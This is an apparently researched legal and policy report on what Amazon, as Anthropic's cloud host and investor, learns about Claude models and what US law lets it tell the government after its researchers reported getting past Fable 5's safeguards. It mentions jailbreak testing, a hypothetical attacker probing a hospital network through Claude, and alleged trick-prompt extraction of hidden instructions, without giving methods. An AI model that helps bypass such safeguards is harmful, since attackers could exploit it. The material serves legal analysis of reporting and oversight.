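Companies usually promise their large shareholders accounts, budgets and other information in an investors' rights agreement. Anthropic filed one with its prospectus, along with its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The missing details include how much computing capacity Anthropic must reach before Amazon releases more money.

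Amazon pays its remaining financing in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches those capacity targets, so it has to know whether Anthropic has reached each one. It can largely check this itself because it supplies much of the capacity. Amazon would know about a big expansion well before the public did, but it could not tell from this what the resulting model would be able to do.

Amazon gets other information from selling Claude. When a company buys Claude through its AWS account, AWS bills the company, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon also knows who buys Claude through AWS and how fast their use is growing. This would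 help an official find out how many hospitals or power companies depended on a model.

Among a cloud host's staff, the engineers who work on chips probably learn the most about a model's design. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. Since 2024, Anthropic's engineers have worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design business, on later versions of Trainium, and have written code that controls the chips directly. To make a chip faster for a particular customer, its designers need to know which calculations the customer runs most often and where the work slows down. They may be able to infer something about a model's size and structure from this, but they would learn almost nothing about whether it will help somebody break into a bank.

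Early access is the closest answer to that question. Amazon was among the first outside companies to receive a Mythos model under Project Glasswing, and its researchers later included Mythos in the tests that led to Jassy's warning. But dozens of other companies had the same opportunity, and some may have had no stake in Anthropic. Amazon seems to have learned about the model's behaviour by using it, and none of the known terms of its investment would have given it that knowledge.

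### The FTC staff's concerns

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff treated these exchanges of information as a competition problem. Their main concerns were that the partnerships might make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, make it expensive for a developer to leave its cloud partner, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else could get. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

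Anthropic's prospectus supports the second worry. It says that moving Anthropic's work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of computing power less efficient. This difficulty affects reporting as well as prices. A developer that learns its host has reported it to the government cannot easily switch providers, so the host has less reason to fear retaliation.

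The third worry was about competing products, but the same access could also make a cloud company better able to inform a government. An Amazon engineer who understands how Anthropic trains its models could help officials judge whether a promised fix is realistic. The usual remedy for the competition problem is to restrict who inside the cloud company may see a partner's information, for example by keeping what the chip engineers know from the teams that build rival models. These restrictions could also prevent engineers from reporting a worrying observation to anyone senior enough to contact a minister.

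### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has much broader rights over OpenAI's technology than Amazon is known to have over Anthropic's, and it has also had more access to its partner's board. It obtained a non-voting observer's seat after the board dismissed and then reinstated OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

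Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025, as part of a reorganisation that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The terms distinguish OpenAI's models and products from its research.

Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. This includes the parts that matter most for running a model independently, such as its architecture, its weights and the code for operating and adjusting it. Outside customers of OpenAI or Anthropic receive only the models' answers.

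Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's research, which covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems and the models it intends only for research or for use by its own staff. These rights end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft can therefore have rights to models that no customer has ever used, and these are the models a government would most like to hear about early.

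The panel was a new safeguard for Microsoft. Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from later technology by deciding on its own that the company had reached AGI. The 2025 terms require outside experts to verify the claim and let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products even after they do. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would test the claim.

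Such a panel would have unusual knowledge of OpenAI's most capable system, which the company would presumably have to show it, perhaps before release. The members would need to judge what the system could do across a wide range of work. But they would be settling a commercial dispute for two companies. If they accepted OpenAI's claim, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's research, so Microsoft would have a reason to doubt the claim and OpenAI a reason to press it. The announcement does not include reporting to a government among the panel's tasks.

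Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technical progress, which removed one of the main reasons for either company to argue about AGI. The short announcement left the panel's remaining role unclear.

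Neither set of terms shows how much of OpenAI's technology Microsoft's staff examine. Microsoft can hold a licence to use a method without anyone there having studied it for dangers, and the staff who receive the technology mostly use it to build products. Amazon's researchers did look for a weakness in Anthropic's technology, although, as far as anyone knows, they had less access to it than Microsoft has to OpenAI's.

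### What a host sees of its customers' use

A cloud host can also learn about a model from how customers use it. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon Bedrock. If one of them tries to plan an attack with Claude, the evidence passes through Amazon's computers.

AWS began selling Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its launch notice, customers could use the model through Bedrock, where their data would stay within Amazon's own infrastructure, or through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, with AWS handling billing and sign-in. The notice did not mention keeping prompts for a fixed time or having staff read them.

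AWS's notice for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, was more explicit. Anthropic had made the new version a "Covered Model". Covered Models have extra rules on data retention, safety review and access "wherever they're offered". *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that on Bedrock these rules let Amazon keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them. AWS created a new setting for the rules called "aws_review".

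An older setting is named "provider_data_share", which suggests that customers' data used to go to the company that made the model. Yet Mitchell reports that Bedrock does not share data with that company under this setting. AWS may have changed what the setting does without renaming it, or the report may have misstated this. The arrangement in September is clearer than the history. Amazon's employees are the ones who read the data, and AWS's current documentation applies the same 30-day rule to the original Fable 5.

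Suppose a criminal asks Claude on Bedrock to examine a hospital's network for weaknesses. A filter flags the request and an Amazon reviewer reads it. The reviewer can see what the customer asked, how Claude answered and whether the customer rephrased the request. Amazon may also know who pays for the account. Anthropic doesn't know about the exchange unless Amazon tells it. If the criminal uses Claude Platform for the rest of the work, Anthropic may see that part and Amazon may not, in which case neither company sees the whole attack.

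This complicates one of the promises Anthropic made to end the June shutdown, which was to inform the government of malicious activity. Anthropic can report only what it knows about, and for almost half of its sales, another company handles the customer's account. That company may well notice the abuse first, but the published version of the promise binds only Anthropic.

Some large customers will be able to limit what Amazon sees. AWS and Anthropic have built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers use Covered Models while keeping their data in a cloud environment that they control. A bank has good reason to want this, since its prompts may contain details of its clients' affairs. But Amazon's reviewers will probably see less of how such customers use the models. AWS presumably expects a vetted company to be less dangerous than an anonymous account, but a thief who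 steals an employee's password would be trusted as if they were that employee.

Amazon based its June report on tests by its own researchers and is not known to have used customers' prompts. A report based on prompts would be stronger in one respect, because it could show that someone had actually attempted an attack. It would also expose the words of a customer who had not agreed to be involved in a dispute between Amazon and Anthropic.

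### An informant with a stake

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that the cloud providers are "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon was all of these in June when it also became an informant. A shutdown of Claude affects each of its interests differently:

| Amazon's position | Likely effect of a shutdown on Amazon |
|---|---|
| Investor in Anthropic | Its stake loses value if other investors or customers lose confidence |
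| Supplier of computing power | Little direct loss, because Anthropic owes the $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Seller of Claude on Bedrock | It loses its fee on the model, unless customers switch to another model on Bedrock |
| Customer | Its own staff and products lose a tool |
| Rival, with its own models and a stake in OpenAI | Competing products may gain customers |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is the best reason to believe what it told officials. Fortune reported on 4 June that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed for its share sale. Jassy spoke to officials a week later. Amazon had recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter alone (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). By November, each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price added about $1.9 billion to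 the value of Amazon's stake. A company with that much to lose would normally want to be sure of its facts before telling the Treasury that Anthropic's new product was unsafe.

The warning was also awkward for Amazon as a seller of the model. AWS had advertised Fable 5 on Tuesday as having "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use", and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive told officials that researchers had got past them. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have invented the warning to promote the product.

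American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker was damaging his own interests. But this reasoning protects better against lies than against mistakes. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers overestimated what their bypass would give an attacker, and they could have done so sincerely.

The argument also depends on what Jassy expected. Officials first sought a voluntary withdrawal, and the order they then issued was unprecedented. If Jassy expected a quiet fix and a few days' delay, he was risking far less of Amazon's money than the later events suggest. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment reduced the risk further, as long as Anthropic could still pay it.

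Rivalry supports a more suspicious reading. According to press accounts of a leaked version of the prospectus, summarised in RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), the cloud companies increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic warns that these companies could favour their own models. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* notes that Amazon had also invested $50 billion in OpenAI only two months before its April deal with Anthropic. Amazon could therefore still make money from a customer who left Claude for an OpenAI model.

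A rival can gain from reporting an accurate result by choosing whose model to test and which weaknesses to mention, and by going to the government before the developer has had much time to respond. Katie Moussouris says Amazon's researchers tested three models, all Anthropic's. If they had put the same requests to Amazon's own models or OpenAI's, officials might have learned on the first day what Anthropic argued later, that weaker models could do the same work. One innocent explanation is that Fable was new and had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards. People familiar with Amazon also say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, which suggests he wasn't trying to single out Anthropic.

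The published evidence supports the suspicious reading less well than the other. Amazon had far more money at stake in Anthropic's success than it could plausibly gain from a short shutdown. Rivalry better explains what the report left out than why Amazon made it. An official receiving such a report could deal with much of the problem by asking the informant to list its financial interests and to run the same test on competing models, including its own.

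Anthropic warns shareholders separately about cloud partners that compete with it and about government action. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the second warning, in which Anthropic recounts the June restrictions, says similar action could happen again and expresses concern about its reputation among partners and investors. Reuters' account of that warning attributes the restrictions to the Commerce Department and does not mention Amazon. An investor reading it would not learn that a partner's warning preceded the restrictions.

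The conflict would be harder to manage if Microsoft reported on an OpenAI model that existed only inside OpenAI, because officials could not simply repeat the test. They would have only Microsoft's description and OpenAI's reply until one of the companies, which are both partners and competitors, gave the government's own testers access.

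## What US law lets a third party tell the government

No federal law gives companies a general right to warn the government about an AI model, and none generally forbids it. What a company may disclose depends on what it has promised, how it learned the information and whose information it is. For example, a cloud host that has also invested in a developer faces different rules for its own test results, what it learned in confidence, its customers' prompts and its records of computing use. It could therefore be liable for giving officials some parts of a report but not others.

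### Tests of a released model

A third party has the most freedom to report tests it ran on a publicly available model. Federal trade secret law gives developers a claim only against someone who acquires a secret by "improper means" or breaks a duty to protect it. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it was made, and the Supreme Court described state trade secret law similarly in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). Questioning a public model and recording its answers looks far more like reverse engineering than theft. The answers may not even be secret, since other customers could get them too.

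The law limits how third parties can gather information. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so much of the database could be improper, even though any visitor could ask for a single quote. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that a competitor had posed as a medical professional and used trick prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. A host that jailbreaks a model from its own account to see whether it will help with an attack has a stronger legal position than either of those defendants, because it has not lied about who it is and wants to learn how the model behaves rather than copy it.

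The host may still have broken the developer's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The developer could close the account or sue, but it would have trouble showing that its losses came from the forbidden test rather than from the government's reaction to it. Breaking such terms is unlikely to be a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not violated the federal hacking statute, because his job entitled him to use that database. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But the courts have not settled whether getting past an AI model's filters counts as entering a part of a computer that is off limits to the user.

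A commercial motive doesn't make a truthful report unlawful. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, lets companies petition the government against a competitor without breaking antitrust law, unless the petition is a sham. It is a crime to knowingly tell a federal official something false that could affect a decision, even in an unsworn phone call.

### Information received in confidence

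Early access to a model, joint work on chips and large investments usually come with confidentiality clauses. A typical clause covers whatever the developer discloses for the deal, except information that is already public or that the recipient already knew, lawfully got from someone else or developed independently. The recipient may also disclose information when the law compels it to, usually after warning the developer so that the developer can object in court.

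The exception for legal compulsion doesn't cover a voluntary call to a minister. The exception for independent work may cover tests on the public version of a model, but only if the testers didn't rely on confidential information. Amazon's paper on Fable 5 would be a hard case, because Katie Moussouris says its researchers also tested the restricted Mythos. If they used what they learned from Mythos to decide what to try on Fable, Anthropic could argue that even the Fable results were not independent. The answer depends on contracts that are not public.

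Officials can greatly reduce the problem by sending a formal demand, as the FTC did for its study of cloud partnerships. A typical clause would have allowed the companies to answer that demand. An informal request from the Treasury gives a company no such protection, even if it comes from a senior official.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy because enforcing it would harm the public. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), a company surveyed an oil well under a promise of confidentiality and found that the well slanted beneath a neighbour's land. The company told the neighbour, and the well's owners sued. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because enforcing the promise would have helped them hide the taking of someone else's oil. An AI evaluator whose client dislikes its results is in a similar position to the surveyor.

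The exception also has limits. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied tens of thousands of pages from her employer's computers. Another appeals court enforced her confidentiality agreement because she took far more than she needed to support her claim. A host with a worrying test result would therefore be wiser to hand over only that result, rather than everything it holds about the model.

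*Lachman* also involved a wrong the law already recognised. A developer whose model can find flaws in banking software may have done nothing unlawful, so its investor would have to persuade a judge that danger alone outweighs the contract, a question no court has decided.

### The immunity for individuals

Congress created a specific immunity for people who reveal trade secrets to the government. It appears in title 18 of the U.S. Code, in section 1833(b) of the chapter on trade secrets. Someone who wants to use it has to meet several conditions:

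- The person who discloses the secret must be an "individual".
- The disclosure must be in confidence, to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer.
- Its sole purpose must be "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The word "individual" probably excludes companies. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read the same word in a different statute to mean only human beings. A chief executive who called an official might therefore be immune while the company he spoke for was not. No court has yet applied the immunity to such a case.

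Companies had a wider exception before 2016. It covered "the reporting of a suspected violation of law" by anyone to any government body with authority over the violation. Congress replaced it with the present immunity, which is broader in one respect because it also protects against claims under state trade secret law, while the older exception applied only to the federal trade secret chapter.

Neither version does much to help someone report a dangerous capability that breaks no law. A developer that lied to customers about its safety tests may have committed a reportable violation, and state laws on advanced AI are adding duties that a developer could violate. But an engineer who has only discovered that a model is better at hacking than anyone expected has no violation to report. The immunity also covers only trade secret law, so a developer could argue that it can still sue for breach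 of contract.

The chapter's criminal provisions are less of a threat to an honest informant. A person who takes a trade secret commits the ordinary offence only if they intend to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner. Someone who warns officials usually has no such economic aim. The government, which received the warning, would also have to bring the prosecution.

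### Directors, observers and shareholders

An investor with a seat on the developer's board would learn more than an ordinary shareholder but would be less free to repeat it, because directors owe the company a duty of loyalty that includes protecting its confidential information. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, sometimes lets a director share what he learns with the investor that appointed him, as its Court of Chancery explained in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). The investor can't necessarily pass that information on to the Treasury.

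A director who thinks a model is dangerous would ordinarily raise this with the rest of the board, which can decide to tell the government. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must weigh the company's stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. An outvoted director could cite that purpose to defend warning the government without the board's approval. This argument would be new, and the board would probably answer that weighing those interests is a job for the board as a whole.

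Board observers attend meetings without voting. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that two observers were not comparable to directors under a securities law, partly because they owed shareholders no duty of loyalty. An observer's duty of confidentiality, such as that of Microsoft's former observer at OpenAI, therefore depends mainly on the agreement that granted access to the meetings.

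Shareholders without a board seat rely on their information rights, which also come with promises about how they will use the information. The model agreement published by the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, lets investors use confidential information only to monitor and manage their investment. Warning an official about cyberattacks is hard to describe as managing an investment, particularly if the warning is likely to reduce the investment's value.

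Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, overrides secrecy agreements. It forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to a private company, Monolith Resources, and to agreements with people who were not employees. In 2024 it fined J.P. Morgan's securities business $18 million over agreements with clients.

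If an engineer at a cloud host believed that a developer had lied in its prospectus about its safeguards, the rule would protect the engineer's message to the SEC. It would not protect the same message to the White House, and it gives the host no right to speak. If the product were dangerous but the prospectus were truthful, the engineer would have nothing to report under this rule.

### Customers' prompts and answers

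A host that finds evidence of danger in its customers' prompts has to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual describes three main parts of the law: section 2701 forbids unlawful access to stored communications, section 2702 governs what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 governs what the government can compel it to hand over. Under section 2702, a provider may not give the contents of communications to the government or anybody else unless an exception applies. A subpoena from a private litigant is not enough, according to *Privacy*, part of a legal guide by the digital rights group EFF.

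Congress wrote these rules long before chatbots, but there is a good argument that they cover prompts and answers. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) notes that courts have treated website visits as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though the visitor communicates with a computer. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. A prompt resembles a search query, and the model's answer conveys the substance of the exchange. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) uses the law's legislative history to reach the same conclusion about prompts.

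The government seems to agree that the Stored Communications Act applies to AI companies. Pfefferkorn found that an agent cited the act when he sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though she admits that he may simply have copied a standard form for email warrants. Lawyers whose views appear in *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, also thought the act probably applies, but they warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. In March 2026, Pfefferkorn wrote that courts had not yet had a chance to apply those definitions to AI companies.

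The rule for companies that store or process data protects contents only if the provider has no authority to read them for purposes beyond storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the law because they used customers' content for their own business purposes, and the state's supreme court then took up the case. Amazon's staff can read some prompts sent to Fable 5 on its Bedrock service to check for misuse. If a court treated that review as a purpose beyond storage and processing, customers could lose the law's protection.

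If the law does apply, the host needs an exception. The most important one lets a provider disclose contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. For example, if a reviewer saw a customer using Claude to disable a hospital's ventilators, the host could send those prompts to the FBI immediately. If the customer were emptying bank accounts, the exception probably wouldn't apply, however much money was at risk. It also wouldn't cover old prompts that showed the model was dangerous in general.

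Another exception lets a provider give police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. "Inadvertently" fits poorly when a reviewer reads prompts because a filter flagged them, since the reviewer was looking for misuse. A provider can also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property, or with the customer's consent. Fable 5's users on Bedrock must agree that Amazon may read their prompts, but that is different from agreeing that Amazon may send those prompts to the Treasury.

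These rules also protect the developer when it is the host's customer. According to Lawfare, the protected contents include data a company uploads to rented cloud computers to run its operations. On that reading, a developer's code and model weights count as the developer's contents while they are stored on Amazon's machines. A host that wrongly discloses contents can be sued and owe each victim at least $1,000, so a report that includes thousands of users' contents could make it liable for millions of dollars.

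### Records of computing use

The Stored Communications Act limits when a provider can volunteer records of computing use to the government, even though Heim and colleagues class these records as non-confidential. A provider may not knowingly give a government body a record "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" its service, such as an invoice showing that a named developer used 100,000 chips for three months.

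The rule prohibits only disclosures to governments. Under this statute, the host could give the invoice to a newspaper but not to the Commerce Department, although its contract with the developer would probably forbid both. Congress wrote the rule to stop officials from getting around the legal procedures for demanding customer records, without considering warnings about dangerous technology.

The exceptions are similar to those for contents. The customer can consent, so a government that wants reports of very large training runs could get them from hosts if developers agreed to this in their cloud contracts. The emergency exception would rarely help, because a big training run seldom poses an immediate threat to anyone's life. A host might argue that a data centre it built for a single developer is not a service "to the public" and so falls outside the law. It might also report only totals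 that identify nobody, but few companies can train the largest models, so officials might easily guess which customer was involved. Courts have not resolved either point.

### When officials ask first

Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered its concerns about Fable 5 or the government asked for feedback. Which one happened matters less for Amazon's own test results than it would for customers' data.

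The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies that act on their own. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery workers opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the workers' search didn't violate the Amendment because they were private employees. The Amendment does apply when a private company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even though the regulations allowed some of the tests without requiring them, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results. Lower courts usually ask whether officials knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company was mainly trying to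 help them or pursuing its own ends.

A cloud host that tries to jailbreak a public model at an official's request is probably not searching anything private. But if the official asks the host to look through a bank's prompts, the host may be conducting a search on the government's behalf, which would normally require a warrant. The host has a better claim to have acted for itself if it was already checking those prompts under its own safety rules.

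The argument depends on whether customers can expect privacy in what they type. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to get phone location records from Google. The government argued that the user had given up his privacy by letting Google store the records. On 29 June, 17 days after the Fable shutdown, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that obtaining the records was a search. It compared them to emails, documents and other private material that people keep on a company's servers.

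An analysis by Best Lawyers concludes that the reasoning in *Chatrie* extends to what people type into ChatGPT or Claude, "even though the holding does not". That January, a judge in a copyright case had let publishers obtain 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed, noting that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. *Chatrie* doesn't overrule that decision, because it concerned evidence in a civil lawsuit, but the Supreme Court has now refused to give voluntary disclosure so much weight when the government wants the data.

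The lawyers on Perkins Coie's panel said a service's design could also matter, because a court might find less privacy where a user's data passes through several companies' tools. A bank would be in this position if it used an AI agent that one firm built on a second firm's model and a third firm hosted the model.

The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. This could help a hacker whose prompts Amazon had given to the FBI. It would have done little for Anthropic against a Commerce Department order, because courts rarely exclude evidence outside criminal cases. An informal request may also make the host the government's agent without compelling disclosure, so the host still needs an exception under the Stored Communications Act before it can hand over the data.

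### Jailbreaks as cybersecurity information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing in federal law to general permission for warnings like Amazon's. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if other laws might forbid it. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes this override of other laws as critical to companies that feared lawsuits.

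An indicator is information needed to describe or identify certain threats, including a security vulnerability or "a method of defeating a security control". If a model finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, a description of that flaw clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the jailbreak that got the model to look for the flaw also qualifies.

A security control is a measure that protects an information system, or the information in it, against unauthorised efforts to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Fable's filters protect other people's computers by refusing to help attackers. The definition doesn't plainly require a control to protect the system it runs on, so a method of bypassing those filters could count as an indicator. But a judge might think Congress meant only measures such as passwords and firewalls. The act also excludes conduct that "solely involves"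 breaking a consumer's terms of service, and a developer could argue that most jailbreaks do only that. No court has decided the question. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon would be much harder to fit into the definition, because it doesn't endanger a computer.

The act lets a host share information with any federal body, but it generally protects the host from lawsuits only for sharing with the Department of Homeland Security, as Mondaq's *New Implementation Guidance For The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* explains. There are exceptions, including for a company's discussions with its own federal regulator, but a chief executive who telephones the Treasury Secretary may be making a permitted disclosure without that protection. Homeland Security receives the reports through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which the *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance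 April 2024 Update* (2024) describes as a civilian "interface" for sharing such information. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the information must also meet the statutory definition and that the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose.

The protection is also weaker against the developer than against most other plaintiffs. The act overrides other laws, but a separate provision preserves contracts between companies and their trade secret rights. A customer who sued a host for disclosing an attack technique found in his prompts might lose, provided the host had removed personal details unrelated to the threat. A developer suing under a confidentiality agreement would have a better case. Courts have not settled how the two provisions fit together.

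Federal agencies may use information shared under the act only for listed purposes, mostly to do with cybersecurity. No government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, except to develop or carry out rules on cybersecurity threats to information systems. If Amazon had reported Fable's jailbreak under the act, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was not allowed to use the report to justify restricting a model whose release was lawful. Commerce could have relied on the exception, or replied that it had made its own assessment. Nothing public shows that Amazon used the act, and a company that wants the government to take action against a product may have reason not to use it.

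The act is in force at the start of December 2026 under an extension that runs until 11 December. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). After another brief lapse, the president signed a retroactive extension in February 2026, so the act was in force during the Fable affair. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

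The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act until 2035. Thirty-five business associations urged Congress to keep that provision in the final version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The act's latest extensions have come in government funding bills. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter on federal spending from the law firm Steptoe, reported on 20 November that negotiations on the next funding bill were deadlocked. If the act lapses, reports already made would keep their protection, but companies would have no assurance that later reports would be protected.

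A lapse would also affect Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and repair software flaws. According to Federal News Network, industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration considers Gold Eagle dependent on the act's protections. The protection from lawsuits generally applies to reports sent through Homeland Security, so a company giving information to a Treasury programme would want to know which department was legally receiving it.

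### After the government receives a report

A host may worry that its report will become public, and the developer has even more reason to. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food stamp revenue, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

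That test is easy to apply when a company submits its own information. It is harder to apply when a host gives the government a developer's unpublished training method, because the developer owns the secret but the government made its promise of confidentiality to the host. A court would probably protect the method anyway, because the statute doesn't require the person who supplied the information to own it. The answer is less clear for the host's own research on a public model. That research might count as the host's confidential business information, but an accurate description of how a public product behaves is not obviously the developer's secret. If the 2015 cybersecurity act covers the report, a separate exemption applies and these questions don't need to be resolved.

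An executive order from 1987 usually requires an agency to notify the "submitter" of information that may be confidential, and to consider its objections, before releasing that information. In a third-party report, the submitter is the third party. The government could ask Amazon whether it may publish a paper about Fable, and Anthropic might hear nothing. Amazon might have no objection, or might not recognise which details Anthropic considered sensitive. The Justice Department's rules define a submitter as someone who provides information "either directly or indirectly", so the developer could argue that it should be notified too. An official who knows where the information came from could notify both companies.

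The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) protects the developer more directly. It makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises them to. It covers any company's secrets, whoever supplied them. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that only the government can enforce the act, so the developer can't sue under it. A company that has submitted information can still ask a court to stop an agency from releasing it unlawfully. If a third party submitted the developer's secrets, the developer would first have to show that it was entitled to make the same request.

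The act can also make officials reluctant to show a developer the evidence against it, since a report may contain the informant's confidential information. In June 2026, officials described Amazon's research to Anthropic only orally, though no published account links that choice to the act. An agency that wants to give the developer a fair chance to reply could ask the informant for permission to share the report.

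Neither law keeps a report entirely within the government. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a congressional committee can publish what it receives. An oral warning may leave no record to request unless an official takes notes. FOIA also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, as the Supreme Court explained in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). If a chief executive gives the same warning to one of those advisers and to the Treasury Secretary, the public may be able to request a record of it only from the Treasury.

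### What a host that is also an investor may tell

The table assumes that the host reports voluntarily and has no contract term that expressly permits the report.

| Information | What it may usually tell | What it may usually not tell | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tests of a released model | The prompts it used, the model's answers and its conclusions | Anything it knows to be false, or confidential details it used to design the tests | Whether getting past an AI model's filters can violate the hacking statute |
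| Information from early access, joint technical work or investment | What is already public or what it developed independently | Unreleased models' results, designs and plans covered by a confidentiality agreement | Whether a court would excuse a breach to reveal a danger that breaks no law |
| Customers' prompts and the model's answers | What is needed in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury, or what the customer has agreed to disclose | Customers' words, merely to show that a model is dangerous | Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, and whether safety review weakens its protection |
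| Records of computing use | Records the customer has agreed to disclose | A named customer's records, unless an exception applies | Whether totals without names, or records from a data centre built for one developer, fall outside the rule |
| Software flaws and jailbreaks, if the 2015 cybersecurity act is in force | Flaws in software, with unrelated personal details removed | Details that a contract with the developer keeps confidential | Whether a jailbreak is a "cyber threat indicator" |

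## Reports from business partners and rivals: Palantir on Anthropic, US developers on DeepSeek

US law doesn't require an informant to be neutral, and companies often know a lot about the firms they buy from or compete with. According to Pentagon officials, an executive at the software company Palantir warned them in early 2026 that Anthropic might object to a military use of its Claude models. That February, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of copying their models. Neither the warning nor the accusations described a test that anyone could repeat, whereas officials could check Amazon's later report on Fable 5 by repeating its tests.

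### A question about the Maduro raid

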